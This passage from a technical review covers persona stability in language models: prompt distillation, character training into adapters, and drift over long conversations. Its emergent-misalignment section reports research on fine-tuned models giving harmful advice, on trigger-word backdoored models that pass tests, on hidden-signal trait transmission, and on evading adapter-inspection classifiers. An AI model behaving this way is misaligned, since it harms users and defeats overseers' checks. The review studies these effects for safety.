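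The most direct evidence on persona stability comes from a drift benchmark, which tests whether a model still follows its persona prompt as a conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites the finding that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. In Bhargava and colleagues' graph, the prompted model's persona score declines over the dialogue, while the trained model's stays nearly constant and somewhat higher.

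This is what we would expect from a persona that doesn't compete for attention, though the training data may also have contributed. The student copied replies to single questions, which the teacher wrote with the prompt immediately before each question. If the teacher's replies had come from the end of long conversations, the student might have learned the drift too. The debt company should therefore be cautious about using long transcripts if it distils its own prompt.

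*Point of Order* (2025) found a weaker version of the same pattern in long simulations of civic debates. It measured how accurately turns could be attributed to the right speaker, and how much that accuracy changed between early and late turns. The average change was 0.128 for models with only a written persona and 0.080 for fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Some fine-tuned speakers became easier to recognise as the debate went on, so a persona in the weights can also drift towards exaggeration.

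The distillation loss does not require a low-rank update. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a similar loss to train prefixes for long documents, and the prefixes did better than low-rank updates on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A prefix may therefore be better for storing a product manual, even if a low-rank update proves better at maintaining a character through a long conversation.

### Training on the student's own replies

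Researchers now usually call this kind of method context distillation or prompt distillation. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) explains that doing it with a low-rank update needs only one copy of the model, because the program can switch the update on for the student and off for the teacher.

The main change since Prompt Baking is that the student now writes the training replies. In Prompt Baking the teacher writes them, but after training the student has to continue from its own words. If it opens with an overly cheerful sentence that the teacher would never have written, it hasn't been trained to recover. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the student write the reply without the prompt. The teacher, which is given the prompt, then supplies its probabilities at each token of that reply.

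They also reverse the divergence to D_KL(student ‖ teacher). The original direction penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write, which can make a small model spread its probability too widely. The reversed direction penalises the student for giving high probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher. The two changes are independent, and *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes a version that changes only the source of the replies.

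Ye and colleagues tested this with system prompts for answering medical questions and classifying harmful content. Across three models and both tasks, their method beat the older one in five of six comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.3 points, and lost the other by 0.2. It also reduced performance less on tasks outside the training. A small model trained on the harmful-content prompt with their method scored about 4 points higher on medical questions than one trained with the older method.

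Ye and colleagues' student models outscored the original models with the prompt, but *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly did not find this. The later study built on the same code, optimised the system prompt for each model, and also put the prompt back after training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Ye and colleagues' results under February and those from *When Context Returns* under June.

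| | Prompted original, February | Distilled, February | Prompted original, June | Distilled, June | Distilled with prompt restored, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 8B | 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Medical, Llama 3B | 66.4 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Medical, Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 62.3 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| Harmful content, Llama 8B | 75.3 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 |
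| Harmful content, Llama 3B | 69.5 | 83.1 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 |
| Harmful content, Qwen 7B | 72.7 | 78.1 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 |

In June, the distilled model did worse than the prompted original in five of the six cases. Distillation evidently recovers most of what a good prompt provides, and the apparent improvement in February may be partly due to weaker prompts and the extra training on the task.

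### When the old prompt comes back

Restoring the prompt lowered accuracy in four of the six cases above. Across all 14 set-ups, which also included games and mathematics, Wang, Chen and colleagues judged the prompt clearly harmful in eight. With the smallest Llama on medical questions, restoring the prompt turned 15.7% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Their explanation is that training constrains the model's behaviour only when the prompt is absent.

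This conflicts with the gains Bhargava and colleagues got from prompting again. The later experiments trained all the weights, used the student's own replies and relied on a single training seed, so it isn't clear which difference matters. The debt company can't assume that a familiar instruction will be harmless. A staff member will eventually paste the old system prompt into a new tool, and the assistant should still behave well.

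*When Context Returns* addresses this by adding a second term to the loss, which pulls the model's probabilities with the prompt towards its probabilities without it. For the smallest Llama, accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, and only 1.6% of correct answers changed to wrong ones. The term helped less, and sometimes hurt, when the prompt contained something the model hadn't learned.

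Ye and colleagues also compared a frozen teacher with one that changed along with the student. On the medical task, accuracy was 56.8% with the frozen teacher and 50.0% with the changing one. On a box-pushing puzzle, it was 53.9% and 18.8%, and training with the changing teacher sometimes broke down. Prompt Pursuit relies on a changing teacher, so its large gains may be hard to reproduce on other tasks.

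### Distilling a persona instead of a task

Most of this work measures whether answers are correct, but a few studies from 2026 deal with personas. *OSPD* (2026) gives the teacher a complete character profile and the student a shorter one. It hides more traits from the student as training proceeds, so the student has to rely increasingly on its weights for the character.

*EDGE-OPD* (2026) trains a model to identify itself as "EdgeRunner AI". It tests the model with direct questions about its identity, and with ordinary tasks to see whether the new identity appears unasked. The scoring program searches for the name and for phrases such as "my name is", and separately counts lapses into the base model's old identity. This is a useful check, but a name is a very small part of a persona, and the scoring would reward an assistant for mentioning its name while helping with a budget, which would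 probably annoy the customer.

A company can also distil a persona that it never put into words. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) trains soft prompts on a frozen model, uses the model with each soft prompt as a teacher, and then discards the soft prompts. The debt company could train a soft prompt on its best conversations, check the resulting character, and move it into the weights once the staff approved. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) generates a low-rank update directly from a text, without a separate training run for each one.

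Training a persona into the weights can make a model agree with the character's worldview more than prompting does, without making it treat the character's beliefs as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared prompted and fine-tuned versions of characters who hold the beliefs of another era. Both versions almost always claimed the right identity, but agreement with the character's worldview was 86.8% after fine-tuning and 59.0% with a prompt. But in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning hardly moved the internal representations of the character's false beliefs towards those of true statements, and the model defended the beliefs only 14.2% of the time.

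## Training a whole character into an adapter, and what else changes

A one-sentence system prompt leaves most of a character undefined. "Be gentle, and tell customers the truth about their position" doesn't specify how the debt company's assistant should respond to a joke or an insult, or how it should describe itself. Distilling the sentence into a low-rank update, as in Prompt Baking, leaves the same gaps. Large AI companies fill these gaps with character training, which teaches a model a full set of traits, but they haven't disclosed all the details. Maiya and colleagues published the first open version in November 2025. They used rank-64 low-rank updates to train 11 personas into each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

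### From a list of traits to a trained character

Some of the 11 personas, such as the poetic, humorous and nonchalant ones, mainly concern manner. The loving, flourishing and misaligned personas also involve values. For each persona, Maiya and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. In the humorous one, the assistant describes itself as willing to tease people gently, as long as it stays respectful.

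Training starts with pairs of answers to the same question. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers in character. The model in training answers without the constitution, in its usual manner. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard training method, then adjusts the update so that the in-character answer y₊ becomes more probable and the usual answer y₋ less probable. For a question x, the loss is

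L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities, π gives those of the model with the update, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is 0.1. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the in-character answer by 10 and lowers that of the usual answer by 10. The bracket is then 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. In answers of 100 tokens, this takes a change of only about 10% in the probability of each token. Imitating the teacher's answers alone would show the model what to move towards, but DPO also shows it what to move away from.

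In the next stage, the model answers ten prompts about itself a thousand times each, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The model has the constitution in its system prompt while it writes, but Maiya and colleagues remove the constitution before training on the results. These texts supply details that the constitution left out. In one biography, for example, a nonchalant Llama's name stands for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The conversations were much more varied than the self-descriptions, and including them made the trained models less repetitive.

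The two stages used about 6 million and 8 million tokens of text per persona. By Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, storing that much text would take at most 7 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in a rank-64 update. Capacity was therefore unlikely to limit what the updates could learn.

### Which traits a trained model chooses

A model's description of its own personality is weak evidence of how it behaves, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits their models expressed when given a choice of two. A system prompt named two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructed the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 of these comparisons among about 150 traits, they calculated Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. On the usual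 Elo scale, a trait rated 200 points above another would win about three comparisons in four.

Training spread the scores out, strengthening preferences both for and against traits. The loving and flourishing assistants both moved away from traits like arrogance, although their constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour. The flourishing assistant became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving one became gentler and more contemplative. The debt company faces a similar choice, and it could use the same test to see which of the two its own assistant is closer to.

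The three models also became more alike. Maiya and colleagues compared their trait rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the traits in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. This is encouraging for a company that expects to change its base model, since a written list of traits seems to produce a similar character in different models. But all three models imitated the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which also served as judge, so part of the agreement may be a shared resemblance to that model. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters.

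### Telling the assistant to drop its character

To test how deep the training went, Maiya and colleagues gave each model 500 questions and added one of eight instructions to break character. These included instructions to stop role-playing, to use a neutral tone, or to answer in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A classifier trained on answers given without these instructions then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. A higher F1 score for the classifier, up to a maximum of 1, indicates that more of the persona remains.

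They compared the full training with preference training alone, with the constitution in a system prompt, and with activation steering. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training gave the highest average scores across the models, and the self-description stage added to the benefit.

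These results are better evidence of the model's default behavior than of its resistance to users. Several of the eight instructions tell the model to answer as it normally would, or in the way that feels most like itself. After training, the character is the model's normal way of answering, so it can follow these instructions and stay in character. A model that gets its character from a system prompt has a different default to return to when it follows them.

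A customer may reasonably ask for a neutral tone, but a sarcastic assistant scores well on this test by ignoring that request. The instructions are also mild, since they are fixed sentences that nobody tuned against a particular model, and they target style much more than values.

Another test starts with an answer that is already out of character. The original model answers a question in its usual manner, the user writes "Tell me more", and the trained model has to continue. The earlier answer makes the trained model more likely to revert to the generic assistant. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, averaged over the personas.

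| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full character training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Training on self-descriptions and self-conversations therefore helped considerably, perhaps partly because the model practiced staying in character over several turns in the conversations. Maiya and colleagues didn't run this test with system prompts or steering, so we can't use it to compare those methods with training. The test also covers only one follow-up answer. The debt company would face the situation tested here if it switched models halfway through a customer's conversation.

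### Coherence and accuracy

A strong persona can make a model's answers worse. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air to choose the more coherent of two answers, taking into account the traits each was supposed to show. They kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table shows the fully trained model's win rate in per cent.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
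|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
| Activation steering | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| Preference training only | 77.0 | 75.4 | 87.9 |

With Gemma, the advantage over a system prompt is about the size of the standard error (6.2 points), so training may add little coherence. Steering was hard to adjust. The three models needed strengths of 0.7, 4.0 and 525 to produce similar answers, and Llama, when steered to be sarcastic, sometimes produced strings of capitals and hyphens.

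Maiya and colleagues also ran standard capability tests on three of the personas and concluded that only the misaligned one notably reduced capability. The table gives scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
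| TruthfulQA, Qwen | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| MMLU, Llama | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| MMLU, Gemma | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The misaligned assistant's losses may be deliberate, because its constitution prescribes plausible but misleading advice and many of its training answers were subtly wrong. But Qwen also lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA (standard error 1.2) with both benevolent personas, including the flourishing persona, which tells hard truths. The same two versions of Qwen gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The overall effect on capability is small, but the debt company should check factual accuracy separately after training, because an assistant can sound more candid while being wrong more often.

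### Training an exact attitude to risk

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) later applied character training to larger models in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, training low-rank updates for two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion weights. They wanted agents to dislike risking money and other resources, so that an agent with bad values might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion.

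"Gentle" has no correct amount, but risk aversion does. Dhoot and colleagues gave an amount of x dollars the utility u(x) = −e^(−0.01x). The sure amount that is worth as much to the agent as a gamble X is then

CE(X) = −100 ln E[e^(−0.01X)]

For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the expectation is 0.684, which makes the flip worth about $38 to the agent. The agent should therefore prefer a sure $40. It should also prefer a 75% chance of $600, worth about $138 to it, to a sure $5. An agent that always avoided risk would get the second choice wrong.

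Dhoot and colleagues trained each model by distillation on its own replies. The teacher was a copy of the same model that could read the constitution. None of the 960 open-ended practice situations included the menus of options and probabilities that made up the main test. With the constitution in the prompt, all four models followed it about equally well. After training, the Gemma models nearly matched their prompted versions on the main test, while the Qwen models improved much less.

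Some tests changed the form of the decision, for instance by placing it within a longer piece of work. On these, the two Qwen models with their best updates made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked answers in the main test's format. With Gemma, models trained on those worked answers did as well or better. Character training can therefore carry over to unfamiliar situations, but a developer can't assume it will beat training on worked answers for every model.

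The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question where the two options were almost equally good. It had evidently learned to be cautious but not how cautious to be. The debt company could have the same problem with candour.

The wording of the constitution also mattered. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than rules for particular situations on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made results worse. Dhoot and colleagues link this to Marks and colleagues' account, in which a statement of identity is evidence about which character the model is playing. The amount of training mattered even more. The Gemma models changed little over the first couple of million tokens and then improved sharply, so someone who stopped early would have concluded that the method didn't work.

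*OSPD*, which gradually shortens the profile given to the student, also measures how much of a character has moved into the weights. It tests the trained model with a full profile of about 2,000 tokens and with a summary of about 100, then divides the summary score by the full-profile score. A ratio near 1 suggests that the weights supply what the summary omits. But a model that performs equally badly with both texts also has a ratio of 1, so the ratio has to be read alongside the two scores.

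### Why traits move together

All four risk-averse models also showed a stronger preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. This was the largest consistent side effect, and no constitution had specified it. Their inclination to seek power changed only modestly. Risk aversion and a preference for earlier rewards plausibly go together in human writing, since a person who dislikes gambling may also prefer cash today to a promise. However, Dhoot and colleagues measured the shift toward earlier rewards against the untrained models, so the distillation itself may have contributed. For some other measures, they also trained updates on control constitutions. On one such measure, both Qwen models' preferences became less decisive, but no more so than with the controls.

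*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a possible reason why traits change together. Researchers had a model play 275 roles and averaged its internal activations for each role into one vector. A few directions accounted for most of the variation among these vectors. If traits are directions in such a small space, they have to overlap. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, so any third trait overlaps with at least one of them. When two trait directions have a cosine of 0.6, moving the model 10 units along one also moves it 6 units along the other.

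The training loss does not prevent this, because it is computed only on the replies in the training data. Unless some of those replies show warmth, an update that makes the assistant candid and a little cold has no higher loss than one that only makes it candid. The overlap can also be useful. It may explain why Maiya and colleagues' loving assistant became less arrogant without much instruction about arrogance.

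### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, is a striking case of traits changing together. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. As they expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, in one case suggesting that a user who complained about her husband hire a hitman.

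On a set of questions, 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues selected the questions for this test, so the percentages don't predict how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Because the insecure code was identical, they suggest that the assistant's apparent intent causes the effect. Someone who slips flaws into code without being asked is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies them to a teacher. This fits the idea that training selects a character and that each example is evidence about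 who is speaking.

The debt company could cause a milder version by accident. Suppose it trains its assistant on old letters from an adviser who steered customers towards expensive loans. The assistant might learn that it is the sort of adviser who doesn't care about customers, and act that way even in conversations that never mention loans. Human-written data can have this effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) trained low-rank updates on two sets of chemistry answers that people had posted online. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the set of most downvoted answers caused more.

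Removing suspicious examples from training data may not prevent misalignment. The *Nature* paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The experimenters deleted every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment. A company that uses training data written by a model should therefore check that model's character as well as the data.

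Ordinary safety tests can miss the problem. Betley and colleagues found that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but sometimes gave harmful answers to harmless ones. These answers became more common when a question resembled the training data in format, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string. Stopping the training early wasn't a simple remedy, because it couldn't cleanly separate skill at the task from misalignment.

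### A shift along one direction

A rank-1 update is enough to cause emergent misalignment. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an update contains only 8,192 numbers, as many as two soft-prompt vectors in the Llama model. It always pushes the matrix's output along the same direction, and the input changes only the size and sign of the push. The update therefore works like activation steering whose strength varies from token to token.

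Turner and colleagues introduced this design in 2025 in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Their training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report misalignment rates of up to 40% from training on these three kinds of advice, though that figure isn't specific to rank-1 updates.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with the financial advice. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on 6,000 questions, using either a single rank-1 update with α = 256 or rank-32 updates throughout the model. At regular points in training, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and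 above 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count.

Both kinds of update produced emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues then trained the misaligned model on safe answers to the same questions, and about 40 examples seemed to cure it. The cure seemed permanent, because another round of training on risky advice didn't bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again after curing it. Turner and colleagues had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the update's vectors, but Rao and colleagues found no consistent connection between the two.

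Emergent misalignment is therefore reproducible, but how quickly it appears to arise or disappear depends on superficial features of the data. If the debt company corrects a bad update with new conversations, it should match their length and format to the old ones. Otherwise the assistant may learn to be kind in long answers while its short answers stay the same.

The success of a single direction suggests that the harmful character was already in the model and training only had to strengthen it. Rao and colleagues cite two findings that support this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a toxic-persona feature inside the model whose activity predicted the effect, and another paper found that models trained on different data developed similar misaligned directions.

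### Inspecting an update before anyone runs it

An update is a file of numbers, so an auditor might be able to detect a harmful one without prompting the model. Paul (2026) tested this in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, using 38 rank-8 updates for a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Ten came from training on good answers. Others came from DPO with the preferences reversed, which trained the model to prefer either the more harmful or the less helpful answer. Ten more came from writing steering vectors directly into the matrices, without any training.

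For each layer, Paul computed BA and broke it into its main directions and their sizes. A simple classifier then used these features to predict where an update came from. He scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad update above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The classifier scored 1.00 both in separating good updates from bad ones and in separating harmful updates from unhelpful ones. The direction of the change was much more informative than its size, which mainly reflected how long training had lasted. When Paul applied a classifier trained on DPO updates to updates made from steering vectors, it scored 0.00, rating every one of them healthier than every DPO update. An attacker could evade such a check just by using a method the classifier wasn't trained on. But the steered updates made the model produce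 gibberish, so they may be a poor guide to attacks that work.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The good updates came from ordinary supervised training and the bad ones mostly from DPO, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful updates avoids this problem, but its test set had only five updates. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would rank them perfectly one time in ten. The updates for each objective also shared their settings and random seed and differed mainly in how long they were trained, which makes the objectives easier to tell apart than they would be in updates from unrelated developers.

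Paul also tested whether the classifier's score predicts behaviour. Models with harmful updates complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for models with good updates. Across 24 updates, the score's rank correlation with compliance was 0.72. Nearly every score was close to 0 or 1, so most of this correlation comes from the gap between the two groups, and the score can't distinguish a slightly harmful update from a very harmful one.

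This kind of inspection might one day help a website that hosts thousands of updates decide which to examine first. For the debt company, the most immediate risk is an assistant that agrees with everything, and Paul notes that no public dataset clearly labels agreeable answers against honest ones. The company would learn more from questioning the model before and after training than from inspecting the update, and this can take little compute. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) trains updates on 900 examples each and tests them with 240 harmful requests, two held-out categories of harm and 360 questions about attitudes. All its training took a few hours on one graphics processor, and all its testing took 5 to 10 hours.

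### Limiting the shift during training

Developers can also use activation steering to watch for changes in character and perhaps to prevent them. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits. A program can derive a persona vector from a written description of the trait. A developer can then track, for example, how far the activations move along the "sycophantic" direction during training.

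If the trait has already increased, the developer can subtract the vector while the model runs. More surprisingly, the developer can add the vector during training to prevent the increase. Suppose the debt company's conversations are mostly good but slightly flattering. Ordinary training fits them partly by changing the weights to make the model more flattering. If the added vector already supplies the flattery, the weights need to change less in that direction. The company removes the vector after training, which should also remove the flattery. The textbook presents this as preventive training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses adapters towards the same goal of making capabilities generalise without unwanted side effects.

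Betley and colleagues' control, in which the user asks for insecure code, suggests an easier measure, which is to give the odd behaviour an innocent explanation in the training text. If the company needs examples of harsh replies, it could have the customer ask for bluntness first. The assistant should then learn that it can be blunt on request, not that it is a harsh person. This could go wrong if anyone who makes a similar request can still get the behaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained models that became misaligned only when a trigger word appeared, and those models would have passed tests without the trigger.

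### Whether soft prompts and prefixes spill over too

There seems to be no published test of emergent misalignment with soft prompts or prefixes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* covers only low-rank updates, as do Rao and colleagues. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that put worked examples in the prompt. In the *Peer Review File* for Betley and colleagues' paper, a referee summarises the results as showing no emergent misalignment in that case. That summary covers one set of experiments, and putting examples in a prompt differs from training vectors on thousands of them.

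There is some mathematical reason to expect a prefix to change more than the behavior it was trained for. A prefix adds a bias to the output of each attention head, and a rank-1 update can shift a model's whole character by pushing along one direction. If a prefix can select one of several skills a model already has, it can presumably select a malicious adviser persona too. In persona experiments, soft prompts have had milder side effects, such as the less natural conversation in *FATE-5*.

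A simple, direct test would be to train a prefix and a low-rank update on the same risky financial advice until both models gave equally risky answers about money, and then ask each model the eight harmless questions. If the prefix affected those answers less, developers would have a reason to prefer it for narrow changes in behaviour. Even if it affected them just as much, developers could undo the damage by deleting the prefix.

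## How a persona holds up over a long conversation

The debt company's prefix may work well for a customer who asks one question and leaves. If the customer stays for an hour, the model's attention is split between the prefix and thousands of tokens of dialogue. By simple arithmetic, the prefix could lose most of its influence.

Suppose the prefix has a total softmax weight of 200 in some attention head (the sum of exp(z) over its match scores z), and every later token has a weight of 1. After n tokens of conversation, the prefix's attention share is

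p(n) = 200/(200 + n)

The prefix's share is 50% after 200 tokens, 17% after 1,000 and about 2.4% after 8,000. Its contribution to the head's output is proportional to that share, so it is about 20 times smaller after 8,000 tokens than after 200.

This is an idealisation, because real tokens have unequal weights that change with every query, and a trained prefix may attract more weight than this. If training raised all the prefix's scores by 3, its weight would grow about twentyfold, and it would still have a third of the attention after 8,000 tokens. But it would have 95% after 200 tokens, leaving little for the customer's opening question. No single weight suits both lengths, and training only on short conversations does nothing to push the prefix towards a weight that suits long ones.

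### The first careful measurement of drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues measured how system prompts lose their effect. They wrote 100 prompts of five kinds, which set a character, a language, an answer format, a way of answering multiple-choice questions, or facts to remember. Each prompt came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. For "Always reply in French", the probe asks what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French.

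Li and colleagues had two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. They then returned to each round, replaced the partner's message with the probe question and had the agent answer again, so the probes never affected the conversation. Across 200 conversations, the agent followed its own prompt less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, although it received only the partner's replies, not the prompt itself. GPT-3.5 followed its own prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

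Only one of the five kinds of prompt describes a character, so the benchmark measures obedience to instructions more than persona.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked how much attention one head of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave to the system prompt over 12 conversations. The prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the agent wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If added text simply diluted the prompt, the share would instead decline smoothly, because the agent's own words would dilute it as much as its partner's.

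They explain this geometrically, using a simplified model without feed-forward networks. In it, the tokens the model writes stay within the narrow range of directions that earlier tokens already cover, while another speaker's tokens can add new directions. This only loosely matches the level stretches and drops in attention, because the theory describes the range of directions and not attention itself. One of its results assumes that the other speaker's tokens point in random directions. Even then, it takes about 33,000 tokens to guarantee that they cover all 8,192 dimensions of the larger model, which is eight times as many as Llama 2 can read at once.

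If the pattern holds in other heads and models, the number of turns matters as well as the number of tokens. A customer who sends many short messages could then weaken the persona faster than one who sends a few long ones.

### Whether lost attention causes the drift

Li and colleagues say they observed only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also measured the two in different models, drift in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and attention in the smaller one. Many things change as a conversation grows, and any of them could weaken a persona.

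They then intervened on attention directly with a method called split-softmax. Let π be the system prompt's total attention share and αᵢ the fraction that token i receives. Split-softmax raises the prompt's share to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, by rescaling the fractions:

- α′ᵢ = (πᵏ/π) αᵢ for tokens in the system prompt
- α′ᵢ = ((1 − πᵏ)/(1 − π)) αᵢ for all other tokens

The new fractions still sum to one, and the ratios within each group stay the same. With k = 0.5, a share of 50% becomes 71% and a share of 2.4% becomes 16%, so the method helps most where the share has fallen furthest. It requires access to the model's internals, which the debt company has, but no training. It should also work on the positions of a prefix.

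Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives. The simpler one repeats the system prompt before some of the partner's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of probabilities. All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a fair comparison uses settings that lower it by about the same amount. At those settings, split-softmax kept the agent at least as close to its prompt as the alternatives did. But it did best early in the conversation, and repeating the prompt worked better in later rounds. The debt company cares most about the later rounds, so repetition may suit it better, even though it takes up space in the context.

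The experiment shows that a model follows its prompt more closely when it attends more to the prompt, but not that lost attention caused the drift. Extra attention would probably help whatever the cause was, and split-softmax had its largest advantage near the start, before the prompt had lost much attention.

Another experiment points to a cause that has little to do with attention share. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had pairs of models play a client and an adviser, and changed only how the program labelled the earlier messages. In one version, each model read an ordinary transcript with fixed role labels. In the other, the program marked each message as the reading model's own or its partner's. The words and their order were the same, so the persona competed with the same amount of text in both versions.

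Relabelling mostly reduced drift, which Luo and Laban measured as the change in a model's answers to questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation. It had a larger effect on echoing, in which a model takes on its partner's role. Human annotators found echoing in 9–82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the relabelled one. Models can evidently lose a persona because they mix up who said what. This is unlikely to explain all of the drift in the Llama 2 experiment, where the standard chat format already marked each speaker. The debt company can easily rule out this cause by checking that its software labels every message correctly.

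### Drift in the models of 2026

Newer models still drift. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested 23 of them on a real programming session of 1,242 turns. They copied the session at 12 points, asked each copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy. A model asked for its favourite programming language may say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it may name Python and praise it. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the usual assistant manner.

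As a control, Ding and colleagues replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The average gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points, and neither a model's family nor its reasoning tier predicted it well. In many models, the drift was already present at the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Compaction, in which the program condenses older parts of the session to save space, didn't reliably remove the drift.

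The control is good evidence that length alone doesn't explain this drift. Attention could still play a part, since real text may attract more of it than filler. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones shifted the models' manner by a comparable amount, so the drift seems to depend on the kind of text in the context more than on the particular history.

Naming a favourite language is harmless, but the same sessions also made some models ignore a format instruction and write much longer answers in ordinary chat. Inserting a single exchange that reminded the model of its identity and gave an example of the desired answer restored the usual manner in nearly all the models that received it. Results from placebo exchanges suggest that any short change of tone produces part of this effect, regardless of the reminder's content.

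A persona's stability also depends on the topic. Lu and colleagues had a model play the user in 100 conversations on each kind of topic, each up to 15 turns long. The three models they tested stayed close to the Assistant character when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved far from it when the user was working through emotional problems or asking about AI self-awareness. The results may differ from those of the programming sessions because the conversations differed in length, or because Lu and colleagues tracked internal activations rather than answers to personal questions. The results are a warning for the debt company, whose customers are often distressed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a finding that instructions encouraging debate made personas less stable when several models talked together. That is also a warning, because the company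 wants an assistant that disagrees with customers when it has to.

### Reminders slow the drift

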